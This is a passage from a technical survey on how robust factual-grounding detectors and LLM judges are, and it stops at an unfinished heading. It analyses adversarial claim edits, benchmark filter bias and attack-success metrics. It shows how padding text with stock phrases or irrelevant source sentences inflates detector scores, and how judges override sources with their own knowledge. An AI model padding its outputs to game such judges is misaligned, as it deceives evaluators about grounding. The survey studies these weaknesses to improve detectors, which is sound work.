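Writing such claims by hand is slow, and automatic word swaps often produce ungrammatical sentences. *AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) instead edits a graph of the claim's meaning and turns the result back into text. The graph uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation for the events and participants in a sentence and the relations between them. Sentences with the same meaning but different grammar should get the same graph.

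GPT-4o carries out every step. The prompt for the first step includes the sentence "Patrick Makau finished the marathon in 2 hours", whose graph, slightly simplified, is:

```
finish
  who:  Patrick Makau
  what: run
          who:      Patrick Makau
          what:     marathon
          duration: 2 hours
```

An invented edit to this claim shows how the method works:

1. GPT-4o parses the claim into the graph, guided by ten examples.
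2. It edits the graph as instructed. To negate the claim, it adds a negative marker to "finish".
3. It writes the new graph as a sentence, "Patrick Makau did not finish the marathon in 2 hours".
4. It compares the two sentences and answers whether they contradict each other. If they do, the new claim stays in the dataset with the opposite label. If not, the claim is dropped.

Dhole and colleagues designed 17 kinds of edit and kept those they thought had a guaranteed effect on the label. They discarded others, including metaphors and rhetorical questions. Edits meant to preserve the label add a topic, a source of information or a smaller event, reverse the sentence's structure, shift its focus, or hedge it. Edits meant to flip the label add or remove "not", insert words such as "hardly", or express doubt. Two further kinds edit the sentence directly by replacing names, dates or numbers.

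The filter for preserved labels is weaker than the paper describes. The original and edited claims are supposed to entail each other, but the published prompt checks only whether they are consistent. The edited claim "Makau finished the marathon in 2 hours, according to industry insiders" would pass because it is consistent with the original, even though the original doesn't entail the added statement about insiders.

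### Are the labels right?

The paper compares the automatic labels with human ones, and people agreed with 23 of 24 preserved labels but only 13 of 33 flipped ones. Even a perfect detector would score 39% on the flipped claims, less than random guessing between two labels. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for agreement on flipped labels runs from 25% to 56%, but most of those labels may well be wrong.

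The researchers therefore made AdvERSEM-Test by hand. They applied the edits to the first 20 claims of the FEVER 2.0 test set and revised the results until each showed the intended change. The finished test set has 200 claims, 120 with preserved labels and 80 with flipped labels.

Hand-checking ensures that the edit is in the sentence, but not that it flips the label. Sentences about doubt are the hardest case. If the source says that Makau finished in two hours, the method labels "The general public doubts that Patrick Makau finished the marathon in 2 hours" as refuted. But people can doubt something true, so the source neither supports nor refutes this claim about public opinion.

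The source doesn't mention public opinion, so the new claim is still ungrounded under the definition used so far, and the label is right but for the wrong reason. When the original claim is false, the flipped label is wrong. One of the paper's examples starts from the claim that the screenwriter Andrew Kevin Walker was born in 1864 and adds that the general public doubts this. Walker was born in 1964, so the original is refuted and the flipped label would be "supported". But a Wikipedia article about Walker is unlikely to mention what the public thinks of his birth date, so a detector is right to flag the new claim.

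Some preserved labels have the same problem. Adding "according to industry insiders" to a grounded claim makes it ungrounded under the strict rule, unless the source mentions those insiders. Similarly, a claim about the album *Honeymoon* that is extended with "and it was released in 2015" is grounded only if the source gives the year. Such additions account for 60 of the 120 claims with preserved labels. The test counts a detector as wrong if it rejects such an addition to a supported claim, even though a strict grounding detector should reject it.

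A third option, "not enough information", would avoid most of these problems, but Dhole and colleagues asked every model to choose only between "supports" and "refutes".

### Results by type of edit

The table gives accuracy on AdvERSEM-Test for GPT-4o, prompted without examples, and for two fine-tuned versions of the smaller GPT-4o mini. One version had ordinary training on FEVER 2.0 claims, and the other was also trained on edited versions of them. Most rows cover 20 claims, so one answer changes a score by 5 points:

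| Edit | Label | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini, ordinary training | GPT-4o mini, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a topic | Preserved | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adds a source of information | Preserved | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Adds a smaller event | Preserved | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Reverses the structure | Preserved | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hedges | Preserved | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shifts the focus | Preserved | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
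| Negates with an adverb, such as "definitely not" | Flipped | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Adds "not" (17 claims) | Flipped | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Removes "not" (3 claims) | Flipped | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Adds a word such as "hardly" | Flipped | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Expresses doubt | Flipped | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average over edits | | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.850 |

GPT-4o scored 0.80 to 0.95 on claims with preserved labels and 0.50 to 0.67 on claims with flipped labels. Overall, it was right on about 89% of the first group and 57% of the second. Dhole and colleagues conclude that language models often fail on label-flipping edits, especially negation, and do worst on hedging.

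The doubt row is poor evidence for this because the correct answer is debatable. Some of the other sentences are hard for people too, such as one saying that the band Exotic Birds "hardly rejected" being an opening act. The best evidence of a real weakness is the row where the edit adds a plain "not", since the label there is clear. GPT-4o got 11 of those 17 claims right, but Gemini 2.0 Flash got 15, so the weakness isn't common to all models of that generation.

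The table also can't show how many errors the edits caused. GPT-4o was right on 83% of the unedited FEVER 2.0 test claims, but the paper doesn't give GPT-4o's verdicts on the 20 original claims behind AdvERSEM-Test. GPT-4o may have already misjudged some of those claims before they were edited.

### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training raised GPT-4o mini's average from 0.784 to 0.850. The model gave 14 more correct answers out of 199, 13 of them on flipped labels. Part of the gain reverses a loss caused by ordinary training. On claims with words such as "hardly", the model scored 0.70 before any training, 0.55 after ordinary training and 0.80 after adversarial training.

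Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from an average of 0.652 without training to 0.745 with ordinary training and 0.771 with adversarial training. The paper's summary lists the untrained model's average as 0.792, which doesn't match the paper's breakdown by type of edit.

AdvERSEM-Test uses the same kinds of edit as the training data, so the gain doesn't show that the detector would handle a new kind. Dhole and colleagues also tested the trained models on edited claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims checked against web pages. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.621 on these with ordinary training and 0.674 with adversarial training. The new domain makes this a harder test, but the kinds of edit are the same, and this time GPT-4o assigned the labels without a hand check.

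The gain on AVeriTeC came from the four label-flipping edits to the meaning graph, where average accuracy rose from 0.385 to 0.597. Average accuracy on the six label-preserving edits fell from 0.830 to 0.788. If most of the flipped labels on AVeriTeC are as unreliable as the human check suggests, a detector that had really improved would have agreed with them less often. The rise could mean that the detector learned how GPT-4o tends to assign labels, since the training labels came from the same procedure.

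The published figures on the filter make this more plausible. In the FEVER training data, GPT-4o could add a "not" to 68% of the claims, but only 7% of all claims had a negated version that passed the filter. For 63% of the claims, a version expressing doubt passed. The clearest contradictions were therefore the rarest, and the doubtful ones made up nearly half of the flipped claims that came from edited graphs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but GPT-4o must often have failed either to write the negation or to recognise it.

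### When one model writes, filters and takes the test

GPT-4o wrote the edited claims, filtered them, and was then one of the models tested on them. If it misreads "hardly" while filtering, it may drop a valid claim that it would also have misjudged in the test. Dropping such claims makes the test easier for GPT-4o and for any model with similar weaknesses.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured this effect on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 20 people judged each of the 348 English pairs, and 12 people judged each of the 1,693 Quebec French pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked the same pairs.

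When asked which sentence was better, the three models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of the English pairs, more often than a panel of five people did. But most labels were already correct. Of the pairs whose label people rejected, the models identified only 9% to 20%, while a single person identified 47%.

The models also tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on pairs whose labels people agreed with. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini, their main filter, had wrongly flagged than on those it had accepted. Removing all flagged pairs raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

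Grammar is a different task from grounding, so the effect may differ in size. The mechanism probably carries over, because a model that checks labels and a model being tested can misread the same sentences. In AdvERSEM, the hand-checked set is less exposed to this bias than the AVeriTeC results, although language models also helped revise some claims.

### Attacks that correct the error

An attack can also seem to succeed because the rewritten claim is no longer false. Cen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B to each rewrite 400 refuted claims in five ways. The claims came from FEVER, the Wikipedia dataset that preceded FEVER 2.0. They tested the 4,000 rewrites on two detectors trained on FEVER, one built on Gemma 7B and one on BERT. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of claims that the detector first judged correctly and then misjudged after the rewrite.

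One false claim is that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, while the source gives 2007. GPT-4.1 rewrote it to say that insider reports put the film in 2010, which keeps the error. Mistral wrote that the film dates from 2007 but that some insiders say it was filmed in 2005. Both rewrites got past the detector, but Mistral's no longer contains the false claim it was supposed to disguise.

To exclude such cases, Cen and colleagues break the original claim into small statements and use an entailment model to check that each one still follows from the rewrite. Additional rules compare dates and quantities. Excluding invalid rewrites lowered the success rate most when the rewrite removed or weakened a detail. For one combination, tested on the 375 claims that the Gemma detector had first judged correctly, the rate fell from 78.40% (294 claims) to 0.27% (one claim).

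Removing the year from the example leaves "*Reign Over Me* is an American film", which the source supports. A detector that accepts this claim is right, so counting the detector as fooled is a mistake in the test.

The stricter rate doesn't quite measure what a user of a grounding detector needs. Mistral's rewrite no longer makes the original false claim, but the remark about 2005 has no support in the source, so a detector should still flag the rewrite. For this purpose, an edit is valid if the new claim's label is known and correct, even if the new claim contains a different error from the old one.

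On 400 rewrites labelled by two experts, the automatic check was right 87.5% of the time, but about one in five of the rewrites it called valid were invalid. A model asked to judge validity without first splitting the claim was right only 69.5% of the time. AdvERSEM's filter also judges whole sentences, which may be one reason its flipped labels are poor.

Checking a random sample by hand is a safeguard that takes little effort. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), experts examined 50 automatically edited prompts meant to induce hallucinations and found that 43 were still answerable from the source. For the other seven, an unsupported answer may reflect the prompt more than the model.

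### Changed numbers and newer models

The models in AdvERSEM date from 2024 and early 2025. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on real-world claims with edited numbers. They gave each model a claim and the correct evidence and asked whether the claim was true or false. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on all six kinds of edit. For claims that were true before the edit and false after it, the share of correct verdicts was:

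| Edit | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value with "about" | 93% | 92% | 96% |
| Wrong value in words | 86% | 86% | 96% |
| Wrong range | 93% | 92% | 96% |
| Random value | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Sign reversed, such as −5% for 5% | 39% | 54% | 98% |
| Value replaced with # symbols | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| All edits | 74% | 74% | 98% |

Aarnes and Setty conclude that frontier models are still brittle and that a small fine-tuned model outperforms them. But much of the gap comes from the row with # symbols. A claim that unemployment fell to "####" is incomplete, and labeling it false is a convention that the fine-tuned model learned and the other two had no way to learn. Without that row, accuracy is about 87% for GPT-5.4 Pro and about 97% for the fine-tuned model, which was also trained on the same dataset and edits.

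GPT-5.4 Pro did worse when the edit left a true claim true, for example by adding "about" to the correct value. It accepted 77% to 82% of those claims, about the same as the 78% of true claims it accepted before any edit. It recognised 95% of the false claims before any edit, so it seems biased towards answering "false", which helps whenever an edit makes a claim false. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern on AdvERSEM-Test, doing much better when edits preserved the label than when they flipped it. Neither result alone shows whether a detector compares the claim with the source.

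Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. A model fine-tuned only on unedited claims accepted 96% of the true claims but detected only 9% of the edits that made those claims false. It had apparently learned what true claims in the dataset look like, without checking their numbers.

Aarnes and Setty tested whether training carries over to new kinds of edit by leaving out one kind at a time. Their abstract reports that the gains generalise to unseen edits, but the results are mixed. A model trained without # symbols caught only 13% of those edits, and one trained without numbers written as words caught 62%. A model trained without "about" still caught 98% of the wrong values preceded by "about", but it also rejected 46% of the claims where "about" preceded the right value. Its success on the wrong values therefore came partly from rejecting unfamiliar wording.

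Training on edited claims also failed to help when the source changed rather than the claim. Aarnes and Setty used 5,227 pairs from VitaminC that share a claim and differ only in a number in the source. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both versions correctly, so a constant lean towards "true" or "false" earns no credit. The untrained Qwen3 8B got 84% of the pairs right, and the version trained on edited claims got 54%. For example, the trained version judged that a source giving $24.9 million supports a claim of more than $25 million. It had learned to check whether two numbers are close, which was enough for the edits it had trained on.

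Training on both datasets raised the share of correct pairs to 97% and kept accuracy on the edited claims at 98%. All of these edits were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how the model would do against an attacker who watches its verdicts and looks for a kind of edit that neither dataset contains.

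## Harmless rewording, added text and the judge's own knowledge

An edit can change a detector's score without changing any fact. A paraphrase may score lower than the original, and a false summary may score higher once someone adds a true sentence to it. LLM judges may also rely on what they already know about a subject instead of the source.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tests six detectors for these problems. QuestEval generates questions about the texts and compares the answers, and SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and a small version of MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of scoring. The sixth is GPT-4o mini, prompted to give a consistency score. The researchers revised the study in November 2025, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. For all six, a higher score means a better-supported summary.

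### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These include the share of the summary's word pairs and names that occur in the source, the similarity of sentence embeddings, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. They then sorted the test summaries by how well the network did:

- **Easy:** the network was confident and right.
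- **Medium:** the network was unsure, whether right or wrong.
- **Hard:** the network was confident and wrong.

All six detectors had their highest AUROC on the easy summaries and did much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini dropped less. Ramprasad and Wallace suggest that detectors may rely on superficial cues.

The sorting probably exaggerates the drop, because it also puts more of the mislabelled summaries in the hard group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are mislabelled, and the network judges 80% of the summaries correctly. On the mislabelled summaries, its 40 correct predictions count as errors. It also makes 190 real errors on the other 950, so 17% of its 230 apparent errors come from wrong labels, compared with only 1.3% of its 770 apparent successes. Even a perfect detector would therefore score worse on the hard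 group. The test data include RAGTruth, in which later annotators found many errors that the original annotators had missed.

### Corrections and harmless edits

The next test used GenAudit, a dataset that pairs inconsistent summaries with versions that people corrected with as few changes as possible. A detector should score the corrected version higher. Ramprasad and Wallace also had a GPT model rewrite summaries in ways that shouldn't affect whether the source supports them, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences and replacing words with synonyms. These edits should hardly change the score.

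Some detectors reacted more to the harmless edits than to the corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to harmless edits. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully when people corrected the errors. GPT-4o mini did best. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits. The paper credits the edits to GPT-4 in one place and to GPT-4o mini in another. If GPT-4o mini wrote them, its result is less convincing, because it might overlook errors it had introduced.

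In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tried similar edits on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. On the legal summaries, paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv's from 0.33 to 0.21, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average barely changed. On the other two datasets, paraphrasing changed no detector's average by more than 0.04.

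Both studies report that MiniCheck and UniEval perform poorly on negations that preserve the meaning. In one example from Ramprasad and Wallace, "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" becomes "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". In the later study, such negations lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average score on legal summaries from 0.84 to 0.40.

However, many of the negations in the later study changed the facts. In one example, a problem with neural networks that "remains unsolved" in the original "remains solved" in the negated version. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences seem to contradict the original, but their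 published example doesn't keep its meaning, so a lower score is correct. Ramprasad and Wallace used a similar prompt and only spot-checked the results, so their finding on negation has the same weakness.

### How added sentences raise a score

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for text that raises scores without adding information. They searched the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They then tried a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document.

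On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 higher than real summaries on four of the six detectors. Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting its errors. The gain was often larger than the score gap between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and small ones, such as Llama 7B. On a leaderboard that uses one of these detectors, a stock closing sentence could therefore help a model more than real improvements would.

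Adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source had a similar effect:

| Detector | Correcting errors | Adding a source sentence | Adding an empty phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No clear rise | Little effect | Little effect |
| SummaC-Conv | Unclear | Large rise | Rise |
| UniEval | Rise | Large rise | Rise |
| AlignScore | Rise | Large rise | Rise |
| MiniCheck | Rise | Large rise | Rise |
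| GPT-4o mini | Rise | Little effect | Little effect |

The entry for SummaC-Conv is unclear. The paper's section on corrections lists only QuestEval as unresponsive, but a later section also reports no rise for SummaC-Conv. GPT-4o mini resisted these particular additions, although text addressed to an LLM judge can shift its verdict.

Averaging explains much of the effect. Suppose a summary has two sentences, with support scores of 0.95 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.53. Three added sentences that each score 0.98 raise the mean to 0.80, although the false sentence is still there. In general, adding k sentences with score q to n sentences with mean m gives a new mean of

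(n·m + k·q) / (n + k)

This approaches q as k grows. To reach a threshold t between m and q, an attacker needs at least n(t − m)/(q − t) extra sentences. In the example, reaching a threshold of 0.90 requires at least 2 × 0.375 / 0.08, or about 9.4, extra sentences, so ten are enough.

The examples that Ramprasad and Wallace published show the same arithmetic in two of the four affected detectors. They selected these examples for their large effects, so the rises are not typical:

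| Detector | Claim alone | Added phrase alone | Both together | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the mean of the two parts. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, it is higher than that mean, so the added phrase must also have affected the score in some other way.

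Results for long documents fit this account fairly well. Mujahid and colleagues added one source sentence to each summary and scored the results with SummaC-ZS, an entailment detector that averages its scores. If the added sentence scored 1, the average for legal summaries, which have about four sentences each, would rise by 0.12. It rose by 0.10, from 0.38 to 0.48. For story summaries, with about 12 sentences each, the predicted and observed rises were both 0.06. For the much longer scientific texts, the score rose by 0.05, more than the predicted 0.02.

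The rise is misleading only if the score is meant to show whether the whole output is grounded.

### What the minimum costs

Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the mean stops this kind of padding from raising the overall score. In the two-sentence example, the minimum is 0.10 before and after the three additions. Extra sentences can never raise the minimum above the lowest existing score, and each one may lower it.

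The drawback is more false alarms on long answers. At the earlier example's 5% error rate per sentence, a detector flags 19% of fully grounded answers with four sentences, about the length of the legal summaries, and 89% of those with 43 sentences, the average for the scientific texts. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 10% for 43 sentences would require an error rate of about 0.24% per sentence. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more errors.

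The minimum also doesn't help when true and false details share a sentence. A writer can combine the invented museum's correct opening year, its free Sundays and the wrong year for its move. If the detector gives that sentence a single score, the correct details may hide the error.

### When the source contradicts what the judge knows

GPT-4o mini did well against padding and harmless edits, so Ramprasad and Wallace checked whether its scores really depended on the source. They used ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia with false variants, each supported by an altered article. Suppose a real article gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and the altered one gives 1951:

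| | Real article | Altered article |
|---|---|---|
| Summary gives 1932 | Grounded | Ungrounded |
| Summary gives 1951 | Ungrounded | Grounded |

GPT-4o mini scored the ungrounded summary higher than the grounded one in 0.2% of cases with real articles and in about 3% with altered articles. The average gap between the two scores was also smaller with altered articles (p < 0.001).

The paper concludes that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge, although the judge ranked the ungrounded summary above the grounded one in only 3% of cases. A judge can also rank the two correctly and still miss the ungrounded one. If it gives the grounded summary 0.9 and the ungrounded one 0.8, both will pass at a threshold of 0.5. The miss rate, which the paper doesn't report, could therefore be higher than 3%.

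Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects in a simpler task. They gave 13 judges a question, a short reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one. In one case, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became "Bing Russell", so the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

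The table shows error rates on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. An answer that matches the reference counts as grounded:

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 1.2% |

With the original references, all of these rates were below 5%. GPT-4o mostly rejected answers that matched the strange new reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3 made far fewer errors, mostly misses in which it accepted a true answer that contradicted the reference.

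When the new reference matched the judge's own belief, accuracy hardly dropped, which is good evidence that the judges' knowledge caused the errors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. This suggests that the problem does not persist as models become more capable, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it does.

Random replacements on SciQ were also the hardest condition. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 49 points, compared with 22 points for plausible replacements. The judges read only a short reference answer rather than a document, and Lee and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to summaries or fact-checking.

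### The ELOQUENT tests

Judges can also fail to notice a mismatch that has nothing to do with false beliefs. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, gave three language models a text, a question and an answer, and had them rate the answer from 0 to 100. They then altered the inputs so that most ratings should have fallen close to zero:

| Judge | Normal inputs | Mismatched question and answer (two tests) | Shuffled answer or different source |
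|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 59 and 67 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 58 and 59 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66 | 26 and 49 | 13 |

One mismatch test changed the question and the other changed the answer, but the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which result belongs to which test. Neither test measures grounding directly, because the source may fully support an answer to a different question. The last column is more relevant, because a replacement source usually doesn't support the original answer. Mistral's average fell by only 7 points there, but the column also includes answers with shuffled words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the source.

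In one clear grounding failure from the study, the source describes a Czech political party's election committee, but the question asks how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. A Llama model gave a detailed explanation that used nothing from the source, and Gemma rated the answer at 95.

Šindelář and Bojar suggest treating disagreement between judges as a warning sign. After sorting the ratings into three ranges, they found that Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano agreed on 82% of ordinary answers and 65% of swapped ones. But the two agreed 85% of the time when the question's words were in random order, so agreement doesn't show that an input makes sense.

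### Telling the judge to use only the source

Some recent prompts tell the judge to ignore outside knowledge. The prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) allows only inferences that follow logically from the provided text. A prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) bans facts from outside the source passage and the conversation, but permits paraphrase and filler with no factual content.

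Lee and colleagues tested such an instruction on GPT-4o, along with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when they replaced the reference:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |

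On all four datasets, the instruction reduced the drop by 9 to 15 points for random replacements but by less than 2 points for plausible ones. Plausible conflicts are probably more common in practice, for example when a company's source has a newer price than the judge's training data.

Reasoning helped with plausible replacements on every dataset, but it made the drop larger for random replacements on three of the four. In all 50 cases Lee and colleagues examined where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the judge overruled the reference using its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. These tests covered only GPT-4o, so they don't show how much the same prompts would help GPT-5, which had much less room to improve.

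### Quoting evidence and checking single claims

A stricter approach makes the judge quote the passage that supports each claim, so that a program can check that the quotation occurs in the source. Gemma could not have found a genuine quotation about insulin in the text on the election committee, so this check would have exposed the unsupported answer.

A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim. If an answer gives 2014 as the year the museum moved, the judge could quote a sentence that gives 2004. The claim still has to be compared with the quotation, and an entailment model can do this more easily with one sentence than with a long document. The judge must also be able to quote several passages, because the evidence for a claim may be scattered.

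Checking claims one at a time separates a wrong detail from the correct ones around it, but padding can still raise the score if the score is the share of supported claims. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. It proposes counting only informative claims, each of them once. Repetition has no effect under the strict rule for combining claims.

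Splitting can also introduce errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several ways of splitting the same biographies and found that the method changed their scores. With one method, only 86% of the resulting claims followed from the original sentence. If such errors are independent, a ten-claim answer split this way has a 78% chance of containing at least one claim that its writer never made. The strict rule would then flag the answer unless the source supported every such claim. The paper recommends discarding claims that don't follow from the original sentence.

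Checking claims separately can miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each fact on its own, so the paragraph scores 100%, although it describes a person who never existed. A detector that checks single claims also needs to check that they refer to the same person.

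Claim-by-claim checking seems to help a little with ordinary answers, as in the 2026 tests by Yu and colleagues described earlier. Those answers contained no deliberate padding, so the gain on padded text could be larger or smaller.

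## What robustness and failure rates measure

The same test of the same detector can produce a 15-point drop in accuracy, a 25% attack success rate and a 54% failure rate, because each measure counts different cases and divides by a different total.

### Four measures from one test

Suppose an evaluator tests a detector on N outputs and then on k edited versions of each, all with known labels. Let c_i be 1 if the verdict on original output i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let a_ij be the same for its j-th edited version. Four common measures are then:

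- Clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i c_i
- Accuracy under attack = (1/N) Σ_i a_i1
- Attack success rate = Σ_i c_i (1 − a_i1) / Σ_i c_i
- Worst-of-k failure = the share of all N outputs for which at least one of a_i1 to a_ik is 0

The attack success rate leaves out the outputs that the detector got wrong before any edit, while the other three measures include them.

Take 100 invented outputs, half of them ungrounded, with three label-preserving edits of each. After the first edit, the verdicts are:

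| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Over all three edits, the detector misjudges at least one version of 54 outputs, including 36 that it first judged correctly. The four measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80 / 100 | 80% |
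| Accuracy under attack | 65 / 100 | 65% |
| Attack success rate, one edit | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Worst-of-3 failure | 54 / 100 | 54% |

The attack success rate over all three edits is 36/80, or 45%. A poor detector can also have a low attack success rate. If a detector judges only 50 of the 100 outputs correctly and the edit makes it misjudge 5 of those, its attack success rate is 10%, but its accuracy under attack could be as low as 45%.

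Published results sometimes compare rates with different denominators. In a version of AtomEval that tests a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B detector, Cen and colleagues report that one attack by Mistral 7B succeeded 55.79% of the time, or 33.50% after they excluded invalid rewrites. These percentages fit 212 of 380 claims and 134 of 400. The smaller total is probably the number of claims that the detector judged correctly before the attack. With 380 as the denominator for both, the second rate would be 35.3%, so the different totals slightly exaggerate the effect of the validity check.

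The worst-of-k failure rate cannot fall as k grows. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies prompts that make models break their safety rules, gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt rising to about 60% over 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise notes that, with random sampling, repeating an attack raises its "at least one success" rate without improving the attack.

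Real attempts are rarely independent. With a 35% failure rate per edit, the formula predicts a worst-of-3 failure rate of 73% for the invented set, but the actual figure is 54%. The edits tend to succeed or fail together because some outputs are easier to disguise than others.

### An attack on the model that writes the answer

Sharma and colleagues use similar definitions for their attacks on the model that writes the answer. In their formulas, an answer is "correct" if it is faithful to the source. They use an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge whether the answer to a reworded question is faithful and whether the reworded question means the same as the original.

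The paper's abstract highlights GPT-5-mini, whose faithful answers fell from 72% to 22% on FaithEval, a dataset whose sources deliberately contradict common knowledge. The "50%" in the abstract is this drop in percentage points, and the model lost more than two thirds of its faithful answers. A few other models dropped further, such as GPT-5-chat, which fell from 92% to 38% on the same dataset. The attack success rate for GPT-5-mini was 70.3%. The tables give the sample size as 100, but all the clean and attacked accuracies for the commercial models are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions. The success rate would then match 26 of 37, with a 95% interval from 54% to 83%.

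Their formulas count an invalid edit, a rewording that changes the meaning, as a failure in accuracy under attack but not as a success for the attacker. Suppose that in the invented set 10 of the 65 correct verdicts and 5 of the 20 successful attacks came from invalid edits. Accuracy under attack would fall to 55% and the attack success rate to 15/80, or 19%, so the detector would look worse on the first measure and better on the second.

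Checking whether an attack preserves the question's meaning can greatly lower its measured success rate. One attack method swaps single words in the question and uses a similarity score to limit how far the wording may drift. With a loose limit, it appeared to succeed on every question that Gemma 3 1B had first answered faithfully, but only 6.7% of the attacks passed the validity check. With the strictest limit, the success rate was 80% before the check and 20% after it. These rates come from only about 15 questions.

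The judge's labels add another source of error. Two people checked a sample of 150 examples and agreed with 75% and 87% of the judge's hallucination verdicts. These errors matter more when an attack searches for the answer the judge scores worst, as the two attacks on commercial models did. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that selecting among many responses can amplify a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of faithful answers and its errors are independent, it has a 79% chance of flagging at least one of 30 faithful answers.

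Many successful attacks also did not produce ungrounded answers in the sense used here. In the attacks on commercial models, about 23% of the resulting failures involved refusing, hedging or claiming that the source had too little information. A classifier found unsupported or fabricated content in only 11% of the failures from one method and 20% from the other. It counted misreadings of the source separately, and these can also produce ungrounded claims. Even so, the attack success rate probably overstates how often the attacks produced answers a grounding detector should flag.

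Sharma and colleagues say they aim to find a lower bound on faithfulness. With perfect labels, however, a search like theirs gives an upper bound on worst-case faithfulness, because a better search might find a rewording that lowers faithfulness further.

### One threshold and two error rates

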